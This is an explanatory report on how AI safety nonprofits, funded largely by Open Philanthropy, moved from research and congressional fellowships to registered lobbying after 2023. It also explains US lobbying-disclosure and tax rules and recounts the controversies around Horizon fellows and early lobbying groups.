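# How AI safety groups moved from building expertise to lobbying after 2023

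## What US law counts as lobbying and makes public

AI safety groups are nonprofits whose main concern is catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Until 2023, their funders mostly paid for research, training and government fellowships rather than lobbying. Starting in 2023, the groups founded organizations that lobby legislators directly, and later political committees that spend money on elections.

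Most of this change happened in the United States, where paid lobbyists have to file public reports, so anyone can follow much of it in official records. But those records use a legal definition of lobbying that is much narrower than the everyday one, and readers who confuse the two will misread most of the figures.

### Capacity-building, advocacy and lobbying

Suppose a donor who worries about AI has $150,000 to spend in Washington. The donor could pay the salary of a computer scientist who works for a year in a senator's office as a congressional fellow. This is capacity-building, because the office gains expertise and nobody presses it to pass a particular law. The donor could instead pay a think tank to write a public report in favor of requiring companies to test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) before releasing it. This is advocacy, because it makes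 a case for a policy to anyone who reads it. The third option, and the only one of the three that is lobbying, is to pay someone to meet with a Senate staffer and ask for the senator's support for a bill requiring such tests.

The U.S. Code defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about federal legislation, regulations, programs or nominations. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, and the upper political ranks of the executive branch, but not most senior career civil servants. Paying the salary of a fellow who functions as a senator's employee is not a lobbying contact, because it is not a communication. The fellow is a covered official, however, so a lobbyist who calls the fellow about a bill makes a lobbying contact. The law exempts think tank reports that are available to the public, testimony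 to congressional committees, and written answers to officials' requests for specific information. These exemptions cover much of the daily work of policy experts.

Research counts as lobbying activity if it is "intended, at the time it is performed, for use in contacts" with officials. Two analysts could write the same memo, and only the one who wrote it for a meeting with officials would be lobbying. This makes background work hard to classify, because only the analyst is well placed to know why it was done.

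### Who must register, and what they report

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires lobbyists or their employers to register with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House. Under the law, a person is a lobbyist if they are paid to lobby, make more than one lobbying contact for a client, and spend at least 20 percent of the time they work for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period.

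An organization with a lobbyist on its staff must register once its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 in a quarter, or once it expects them to. An outside lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. According to the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2026), these thresholds took effect in January 2025 and will stand until January 2029. In 2023 and 2024, when the first lobbyists for AI safety groups were registering, they were $14,000 and $3,000.

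A full-time lobbyist in Washington will usually cost more than $16,000 a quarter, so the working-time test is what exempts organizations from registering. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, describes a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One makes lobbying contacts but spends only 15 percent of her time on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent but contacts no officials. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays. By the same reasoning, a think tank could employ ten analysts who each spend 15 percent of their time lobbying Congress without ever filing a disclosure report.

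Registration is due within 45 days of the second contact, or of the date when the organization takes someone on to make such contacts, if that is earlier. After that the organization reports every quarter, within 20 days of the quarter's end. The report contains:

- the general issue areas, chosen from a list of codes
- the specific issues, with bill numbers where there is a bill
- the houses of Congress and the federal agencies contacted
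- the names of the lobbyists who were active
- any foreign entity's interest in the matter
- a good-faith estimate of total lobbying expenses, rounded to the nearest $10,000 (below $5,000, the filer just checks a box)

The 20 percent test doesn't apply to that estimate. A registered organization must count all staff time spent on lobbying, including the chief executive's trip to Washington and the hours an assistant spent writing the talking points. Registrants and their lobbyists also report their political contributions twice a year.

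The quarterly reports are not required to state the filer's position, so a filer that lists an AI bill may have lobbied for it, against it, or for an amendment. They also give a single dollar total for the quarter, with no breakdown by issue. If a technology company lobbied on taxes, immigration and AI, its report lists all three issue areas but doesn't show how much of the total was for AI.

There is also a trap in the arithmetic. When an organization has its own lobbyists and hires an outside firm as well, both file. The firm reports its fee as income, and the organization must include the same fee in its expenses. Say a safety group spends $60,000 in a quarter on its own staff and $40,000 on a firm. Its report should show $100,000 and the firm's report $40,000, and whoever adds the two gets $140,000, of which $40,000 does not exist. The error is not small in practice. LegiList's *Federal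 Lobbying Disclosure Data*, which compiles the federal filings, has firms reporting $2.81 billion in fees for 2025 and organizations with their own lobbyists reporting $3.34 billion. LegiList takes the larger of the two figures for each organization and arrives at $5.33 billion, some $830 million less than the plain sum. (An organization with no lobbyists of its own files nothing, and then the firms' reports are all there is.)

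Adding AI companies' lobbying totals to those of their trade associations also counts some of the money twice. A registered company must include in its total the part of its membership dues that an association spends on lobbying, and the association reports that spending too.

Two correct totals may not measure the same thing, because the LDA lets some filers use a definition of lobbying from tax law. On the form, Method A uses the LDA's own definition, Method B uses the tax definition for charities, and Method C uses the one for businesses and trade associations. The tax definitions cover fewer executive-branch officials, but they include appeals to the public and the lobbying of state governments. The LDA excludes both, yet the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House do not allow filers using a tax definition to subtract them. A charity that spends $50,000 lobbying Congress and $150,000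 lobbying for a bill in California would report $50,000 under Method A and $200,000 under Method B. A filer that chooses a tax method must use it for the whole calendar year but can switch afterwards, so a jump in its total from one year to the next may reflect only a change of method.

### Charities, 501(c)(4) groups and super PACs

How much a group may lobby depends on its legal form. Most research organizations are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and donors can deduct their donations. In return, a charity must stay out of election campaigns altogether, and lobbying may be "no substantial part" of its activities, according to Chung's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2024). The law does not define "substantial". Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018) reports that most tax practitioners consider it safe for lobbying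 to make up 3 to 5 percent of an organization's overall activity.

A charity that wants a firmer rule can elect to have its lobbying measured by spending alone. The allowance is 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes in a year, 15 percent of the second $500,000, 10 percent of the third and 5 percent of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million. Venable's *Lobbying* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the same ceiling. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go on appeals to the public. The scale is generous to small charities and stingy to large ones:

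| Charity's yearly spending | Lobbying allowance | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% |
| $10 million | $650,000 | 6.5% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

A charity that goes over the limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. One that averages more than 150 percent of its limit over four years loses its tax exemption. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had elected to be covered by these rules.

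The limits are looser than they might seem, because tax law has its own wide exemptions. A message to a legislator is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public usually must also urge people to act, for instance by telling them to call their representative. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) exempt "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" even when it argues for a position, as long as it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to judge for themselves. A policy institute can therefore do a great deal of advocacy without using any of its lobbying allowance.

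A 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" organization under the tax code, may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves its stated purpose. Lobbying can be its only activity. It may also take part in election campaigns, though not as its primary activity. Gifts to it are generally not tax-deductible.

A super PAC is a political committee that exists to spend money on elections. Super PACs date from 2010, when two court rulings removed the limits on independent election spending by corporations and unions and on contributions to committees that only do such spending. The Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists who may give unlimited sums: individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees. Foreign nationals and federal contractors may not give at all. A super PAC can buy advertisements that tell people how to vote, but it cannot donate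 to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

| | 501(c)(3) public charity | 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Not its function |
| Elections | None | Some, but not as the primary activity | Unlimited spending, independent of candidates |
| Large donors' names | Go to the tax authorities, not to the public | Go to neither, with an exception for some election spending | Public |

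Neither 501(c)(4) groups, whose funding people often call "dark money", nor public charities have to publish their donors' names. Private foundations, which are 501(c)(3)s that draw their money from a few sources, must publish theirs. Super PACs must itemize every individual who gives more than $200 in a year, and the FEC requires them to record the donor's address, occupation and employer.

Even so, public filings don't always name the people who supplied the money. A 501(c)(4) that buys its own advertisements for or against a federal candidate must name the donors who gave for that purpose, and a 2018 court ruling widened the group of donors it has to name. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Donor Disclosure* (2018), the organization can give the money to a super PAC instead. The super PAC then lists the organization as its donor, and the organization's own donors need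 not be named.

Chung observes that an organization that qualifies under both sections generally chooses based on whether deductible gifts or political activity matters more to it. Many AI safety charities have instead set up a separate 501(c)(4) arm to lobby, while the charity continues to publish research and raise deductible money. The charity in the table that spends $10 million a year may put $650,000 of it into lobbying. If its founders raise another $2 million for a 501(c)(4), they can spend all of that on lobbying as well, and the only drawback is that those donors get no deduction.

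Groups have to raise money for a lobbying arm separately, because the tax authorities may treat a charity's grant to a lobbying organization as lobbying by the charity, and a private foundation pays a 20 percent tax on any lobbying expenditure. Groups also have a reason to set up the arm early, because a charity that loses its status through too much lobbying cannot requalify as a 501(c)(4).

### What the federal reports leave out

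Public campaigning is the largest gap in disclosure. The official guidance gives the example of a company that wants a bypass built around a city. It hires one firm to help write its lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company reports the cost of the plan but not the cost of placing the advertisements. A group or company that advertised heavily about AI, whether to warn the public or reassure it, could therefore report a very small total, or none if it had no lobbyist.

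The federal totals also omit state lobbying, except what filers include under the tax definitions. A group can lobby on a California bill for a whole session without adding to its federal total, unless it also prepared some of the material for federal lobbying. Groups report election spending separately, to the Federal Election Commission. Lobbying by unpaid volunteers does not count. These gaps affect the industry's filings as well as the safety groups', so the federal totals understate both sides' spending, and the filings alone do not show whose they understate more.

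Research and fellowships don't appear in lobbying disclosures because the law doesn't count them as lobbying, unless someone does the research for use in a meeting with officials. A funder could place fifty fellows in congressional offices, pay for many policy reports, and have nothing to disclose under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA). Funders of AI safety work were in roughly this position before 2023.

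## 2015–2022: research and fellowships instead of lobbying

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest early funder of AI safety work. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. It began working on AI safety in 2015. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen recall that in 2016 Open Philanthropy saw at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2036, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

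Open Philanthropy funded research, institutions and training instead of efforts to lobby Congress for safety laws. The main reason its staff gave was that they did not know which laws would help.

### Sign uncertainty

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, described the problem in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). Funders cannot directly bring about a good outcome from advanced AI, so they have to choose intermediate goals, which are policies or conditions they expect to make things go better later. He was confident in very few such goals. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by favoring countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might help, because economic growth can make politics more cooperative, or it might leave too little time to prepare.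 He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, as distinct from whether it can be achieved.

He illustrated the difference with numbers in a footnote. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose the chance of benefit is the same, but the grant has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm and a 40 percent chance of achieving nothing. The expected value falls to 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, so each unit costs $50,000, even though success is still as likely as before and twice as likely as harm.

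The first two rows below are Muehlhauser's. The other two continue the sum with higher chances of harm.

| Chance of +100 units | Chance of no effect | Chance of −100 units | Expected units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | No expected benefit at any price |

A large harm can cancel out the expected gain even if it is unlikely. A 20 percent chance of losing 200 units also brings the expected value down to zero.

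A grant worth 20 expected units still does good on average, but Open Philanthropy wanted each grant to clear a threshold of expected benefit per dollar, and halving a grant's return could easily put it below that threshold. Open Philanthropy practiced "hits-based giving," which accepts many failures in exchange for a few very large successes. This works when the failures achieve nothing, but much less well when some of them do damage. Muehlhauser ran into this problem more often in governance than in technical research on AI alignment. One Open Philanthropy staff member looked into one AI project after another, kept concluding that each was nearly as likely to do harm as good, and ended up funding almost only research and talent pipelines.

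The percentages in the footnote are illustrations, and nobody could measure the real ones. A funder who put the chance of harm at 5 percent would get 35 units from the same calculation and might well go ahead. The argument for holding back therefore depended on guesses about harm, and people in the field still dispute whether the caution was right.

### Preparing for an "AI crunch time"

Muehlhauser was more candid in 2021, when he wrote for readers who already knew effective altruism. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other veterans of the field, and they agreed on very little. They disagreed even on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He suspected there was less consensus than a few years earlier.

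The second problem was a shortage of people. Muehlhauser guessed that only a few thousand people in the world were mainly motivated by longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Far fewer of them had the skills for AI policy. Most of his grants therefore went to people who did not share this view and might never have heard of it. But to choose well among them, he needed to know which goals were worth funding, which was the first problem.

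He advised individuals to prepare for an "AI crunch time," a period of one to twenty years in which people would make the decisions that mattered most. They could build credibility "over many years of dedicated service" and use it once the right policies became clearer. He thought that if the crunch time came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Technology and national security officials in the United States and China would make many of the decisions, as would the companies with the most computing power. Somebody who took a junior government job in 2021 might be senior by the time it began.

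One reader objected that the field had barely tried to settle on goals. The reader had seen little sign of basic steps such as listing plausible goals or running scenario exercises. If so, more work might have reduced some of the uncertainty. Muehlhauser thought that several people, including himself, had tried for years without getting much further.

Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. In an essay on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research came from the expertise, contacts and authority that researchers gained while doing it, rather than from their findings. He expected any detailed plan for controlling AI internationally to fail if it was written many years in advance. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs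 in 1913, but the attempts at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, personalities and technical details that Wells could not have known. On Dafoe's account, a supply of adaptable experts whom the people in power already trusted would have helped in 1945.

Muehlhauser opened his 2020 article with a case where experts did have that kind of access. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on proliferation, and Ash Carter and several colleagues wrote a report for it on who would control the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect." Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with three Senate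 aides, and it became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid for former Soviet states to secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

Muehlhauser offered the story only as an example of how governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He said he was not suggesting that the risks from AI resemble those from stray nuclear weapons, or that aggressive arms control for AI was urgent. One of his footnotes quotes Carter's recollection that the two senators and their aides were already working on a similar scheme, so the report may have hastened the law more than it caused it.

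Nunn-Lugar is also not a clear example of research without lobbying, because an outside expert briefed two senators and then helped write their bill. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which Congress passed four years later, a meeting like that could count as a lobbying contact.

### CSET, GovAI and the Horizon fellowship

By late 2020, Open Philanthropy had made 37 grants that were at least partly for AI governance, 17 of them that year. Most went to universities, think tanks and research groups. Some of the money supported advocacy for the few goals Open Philanthropy had come to trust, such as better methods for making sure advanced AI systems are reliable. Open Philanthropy also funded scholarships, career advice from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran seminars on AI for congressional staff.

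The most notable grant came from Open Philanthropy, which gave $55 million over five years, in January 2019, to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET was to give officials nonpartisan technical advice, starting with AI and national security, and to train people for policy jobs. Open Philanthropy argued on the grant's web page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, that demands for government action would grow if AI kept improving, and that much would then depend on how well informed officials were.

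One reservation Open Philanthropy listed on the same page was that heavy government involvement in AI, "and especially regulation," could be premature and harmful. CSET might prompt such regulation by drawing attention to AI and security, so Open Philanthropy relied on it to communicate carefully. Building expertise could also do more harm than good, because experts in government can give bad advice, or good advice that others misuse. Its advantage over lobbying for a particular bill was that the experts could change their minds later. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $46.9 million in two grants, which took the total past $100 million.

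Dafoe's GovAI began at Oxford and did the same sort of work on a smaller scale, combining research with training for new researchers. It still does both, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes how fellows spent the summer in Washington on research projects supervised by experts.

The Horizon fellowship brought this strategy into Congress and the federal agencies. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had recruited staff for CSET and met many people who knew the technology well but had no experience in policy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that hiring them was risky and that there were few programs he could send them to. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for a first class of fellows in 2022 and housed the program until Zwetsloot could set up a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public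 Service.

Fellows begin with about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. They then approach congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, with introductions from Horizon, and take a post if both sides agree. Horizon pays the salary, usually for a year or two, and the host directs the work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay government staff this way. The work need not involve catastrophic AI risk. One early fellow, for example, helped run the health department's free home COVID test program.

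In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. Pay was well below private-sector levels, partly because Zwetsloot did not want to attract people who would later refuse a government salary. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists pay for the 2027 class as $130,000 plus $20,000 in stipends for regular fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Junior fellows get $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. Horizon reports that more than 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government.

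Offices take the fellows because they have few experts of their own. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported that as late as October 2026, no House member appeared to directly employ anyone to work only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first such employee.

### The Politico investigation

On October 13, 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, by Brendan Bordelon. AI safety groups registered their first lobbyists that year, but Bordelon described influence that would not appear in lobbying reports. He found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the work on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon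 fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal had just proposed that the government license developers of advanced AI, and his office had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws from which their backers might gain. The fellows' backers had ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board.

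David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying for fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby supplying congressional offices with foreign policy staff through a foundation that only seemed independent.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from the harms AI was already causing, such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. She also argued that licensing would entrench the leading companies because few others could afford to comply.

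Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals," did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk, and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the organization had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the program. He denied that anyone involved was after money, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Contrary to Raji, Levine wrote that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular and leave smaller companies with less dangerous systems alone.

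Raji and Levine could both be right, depending on how Congress wrote the law. A license required only for the most capable models would not burden a small company as long as it stayed small, but would be another obstacle if it tried to catch up.

The replies to Stretton and Skaggs were less complete. Stretton's rule covers policy interests as well as financial ones, and Open Philanthropy openly had a policy interest in reducing catastrophic risk, whatever happened to the profits. Applied strictly, however, the rule would exclude many privately funded fellowships, since donors seldom pay for expertise on subjects that don't interest them. Zwetsloot did not tell Bordelon what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Some weeks later, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turned away donors who wanted to influence specific policies. On screening, Bordelon found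 an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also asked for ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview, which suggests a preference in the early recruiting more than a test of belief.

Four days after Bordelon's article appeared, Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington." That overstates the evidence. Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, and he showed that fellows had access to people writing AI bills but did not trace any provision of a bill to a fellow. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff.

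The most direct attempt at persuasion described in the article came from Jeff Alstott, a RAND Corporation researcher who was not a Horizon fellow. In an April 2023 email, he wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers, and he asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. That month, RAND, which Matheny was running by then, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for research on AI risks. RAND's spokesperson said the proposal was still unfinished and the grant had no bearing on the organization's recommendations. Still, sending congressional staff a proposal for a new law is much closer to the legal definition of lobbying than paying a fellow's salary is.

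### Criticism from the right

Conservatives raised different concerns. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold Politico's findings and stressed that Moskovitz and Tuna gave overwhelmingly to Democrats. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work in the United States for foreign principals.

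According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz's letter accused GovAI's staff of lobbying policymakers in person. The letter also counted a conference, public comments to federal agencies and an appearance at a Senate forum as political activities. The foreign agents law defines political activities so broadly that nearly anything meant to change US policy qualifies, including work that the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts. A research group based in Britain could therefore fall outside the Lobbying Disclosure Act and still be accused under the foreign agents law.

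The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examined Horizon again in the fall of 2025, this time over computer chips. Many effective altruists want to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Two of Horizon's published profiles described fellows who had worked on export controls, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The evidence of influence is circumstantial, since many national security hawks wanted the same controls without a fellow suggesting them. The newspaper also counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Horizon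 is a Democratic operation. Horizon repeated that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

By 2026, critics had turned from fellowships to the movement's spending and lobbyists. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years. That total included left-of-center causes and general grantmaking as well as lobbying, so it is a poor measure of AI spending. The group also accused the movement of hiring half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover."

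## 2023: the first registered lobbyists on AI risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months AI was one of the most discussed subjects in Congress. Legislators wanted to know what to do about it. AI safety groups had spent years training people to answer such questions but had not agreed on the answers. In 2023 several groups, most of them new, settled on specific requests, and two of them registered lobbyists.

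### The pause letter, the extinction statement and the Senate

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not, and no leading laboratory paused. TIME reported that many critics found the proposal implausible. In a press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), FLI said the letter had received more than 30,000 signatures and had started a worldwide conversation about AI risk. FLI pointed to the hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House that followed, but these also came after the release of ChatGPT, so it is hard to know how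 many would have happened without the letter.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a California nonprofit directed by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, asked for much less. On May 30 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority," like pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most respected scientists. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easier to sign than the pause letter but gave legislators nothing to vote on.

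Senators were already looking for proposals. On May 16 Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator John Kennedy asked what laws they would enact if they were "king or queen for a day," as WorkLife (2023) reported. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, and Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. Altman discussed how a federal agency might license AI systems. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and Republican Lindsey Graham supported creating an AI agency at the hearing.

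Majority Leader Chuck Schumer thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough, so he and three colleagues held nine "AI Insight Forums" that fall. The Senate AI Working Group later counted more than 150 experts who took part. The December 6 forum was about "doomsday scenarios," and Schumer's *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023) set aside an hour for long-term risks and an hour for solutions. The guests included Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, and the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Ng (2023) called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*.

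Much of this contact was exempt under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. But testifying once gives a witness little influence over what happens to a bill afterward, so groups that wanted to keep calling congressional staff about drafts and amendments needed lobbyists.

### Luke Muehlhauser's twelve policy ideas

Open Philanthropy had held back from lobbying partly because its staff could not tell which policies would help. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, a list of policies he thought would probably help (Muehlhauser, 2023). He wanted the government to require licenses to develop frontier models and to assemble large clusters of advanced chips. He also favored export controls on the models themselves, independent safety testing, stricter information security, reporting of AI incidents, clearer liability for developers, and power cutoffs for large data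 centers. His other ideas were security features on chips, research funding for AI safety and for information security, and an antitrust exemption so companies could work together on safety.

Muehlhauser's position had changed since 2020, when he used tighter regulation as an example of a goal that might do good or harm. He now wrote that the United States generally regulates too much, but that "ambitious and thoughtful regulation is warranted" when half the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

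He was still uncertain. He warned that any of the twelve ideas could do more harm than good, and said that none was detailed enough to put into effect immediately. In 2021 he had looked for goals that would "clearly" improve the odds of a good outcome, but in 2023 he was willing to list ideas that he only tentatively expected to reduce the risk on average. He was also still changing his mind about other policies. A year earlier he had weakly favored subsidies for American chip factories, but he now weakly expected them to do harm, because they might bring dangerous AI sooner.

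Open Philanthropy had not taken up lobbying, but Muehlhauser, one of its senior staff, was now openly looking for people who might advocate for licensing. He wrote that the list gave his own opinions, not his employer's, and that the post was not meant to convince anyone. However, he published it on Open Philanthropy's website and ended it with a form for people who had skills, contacts or money to offer toward "developing or advocating for" the ideas. He and some of his colleagues would read the answers.

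Muehlhauser did not include a pause among the twelve. He thought it was more important to build the means to slow AI down during the most dangerous period than to slow it down right away.

### The Center for AI Safety Action Fund

CAIS set up a 501(c)(4) arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose lobbying registration took effect on September 11, 2023. The Center for AI Policy, a separate 501(c)(4) whose only aim was to get Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, followed on November 20.

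They were the first AI safety groups to register their own lobbyists, but FLI had already paid an outside firm to lobby. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists the bills named in that firm's reports, including a 2021 bill on technological competition with China and annual spending bills for federal science agencies. One of the firm's lobbyists, Tony Samp, had been a policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped run Schumer's forums. FLI had also supported a House bill on AI research in 2020. In a letter to its sponsors, Tegmark praised a provision under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would develop ways to assess AI risks. FLI's early lobbying therefore dealt mostly with research and budgets, while the groups that registered in 2023 wanted rules for AI developers.

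In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported for Semafor that CAIS received money from Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents itself in very different terms from those of the extinction statement. Its website describes its purpose as maintaining American leadership in AI and protecting against "AI-related national security threats." The first of its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* is to make more chips in the United States. The fund argues that American AI depends almost entirely on factories in Taiwan, so a Chinese invasion would leave the United States far behind. It therefore supports more federal investment in chipmaking.

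Muehlhauser had come to think that subsidies of this kind probably did more harm than good. If he was right, success on the fund's first priority would increase the risk that the fund exists to reduce. A group worried about extinction might still support chip factories because it expects American control of the supply chain to make later safety rules easier to enforce, or because the cause wins allies in both parties. The fund's other priorities, such as security for computing hardware and preventing malicious use of AI, are closer to Muehlhauser's list.

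The fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former congressional chief of staff. When CAIS held a launch reception on Capitol Hill in July 2024, he introduced Republican congressman French Hill to more than 100 guests, according to Washington AI Network's *Center for AI Safety hosts DC launch event* (2024). Democratic senator Brian Schatz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, also took part.

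### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another 501(c)(4), in late 2023. Carson is a former Democratic congressman and under secretary of the Army. He already expected AI to transform warfare. He told Axios (*New approach to regulating AI*, 2024) that ChatGPT convinced him to build a team to advise Washington on AI's effects on civilians. Gastfriend ran a telehealth company for addiction treatment and had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard.

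Gastfriend told Matsakis in October 2023 that he was paying for the whole project. By the public launch in March 2024, Carson was contributing too. Institutional donors came later. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action among its supporters. ARI refuses money from for-profit corporations and sources outside the United States.

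ARI tried to answer the objection that Washington did not know how to regulate AI by borrowing rules that already worked elsewhere:

- a board to oversee AI auditors, modeled on the one that Congress created for the auditors of public companies
- identity checks on customers who rent American cloud computing to train AI, as banks already do for their customers
- an "AI Suppliers Group" of democracies, modeled on the Cold War group that controls nuclear exports
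- databases of AI incidents, like those in cybersecurity
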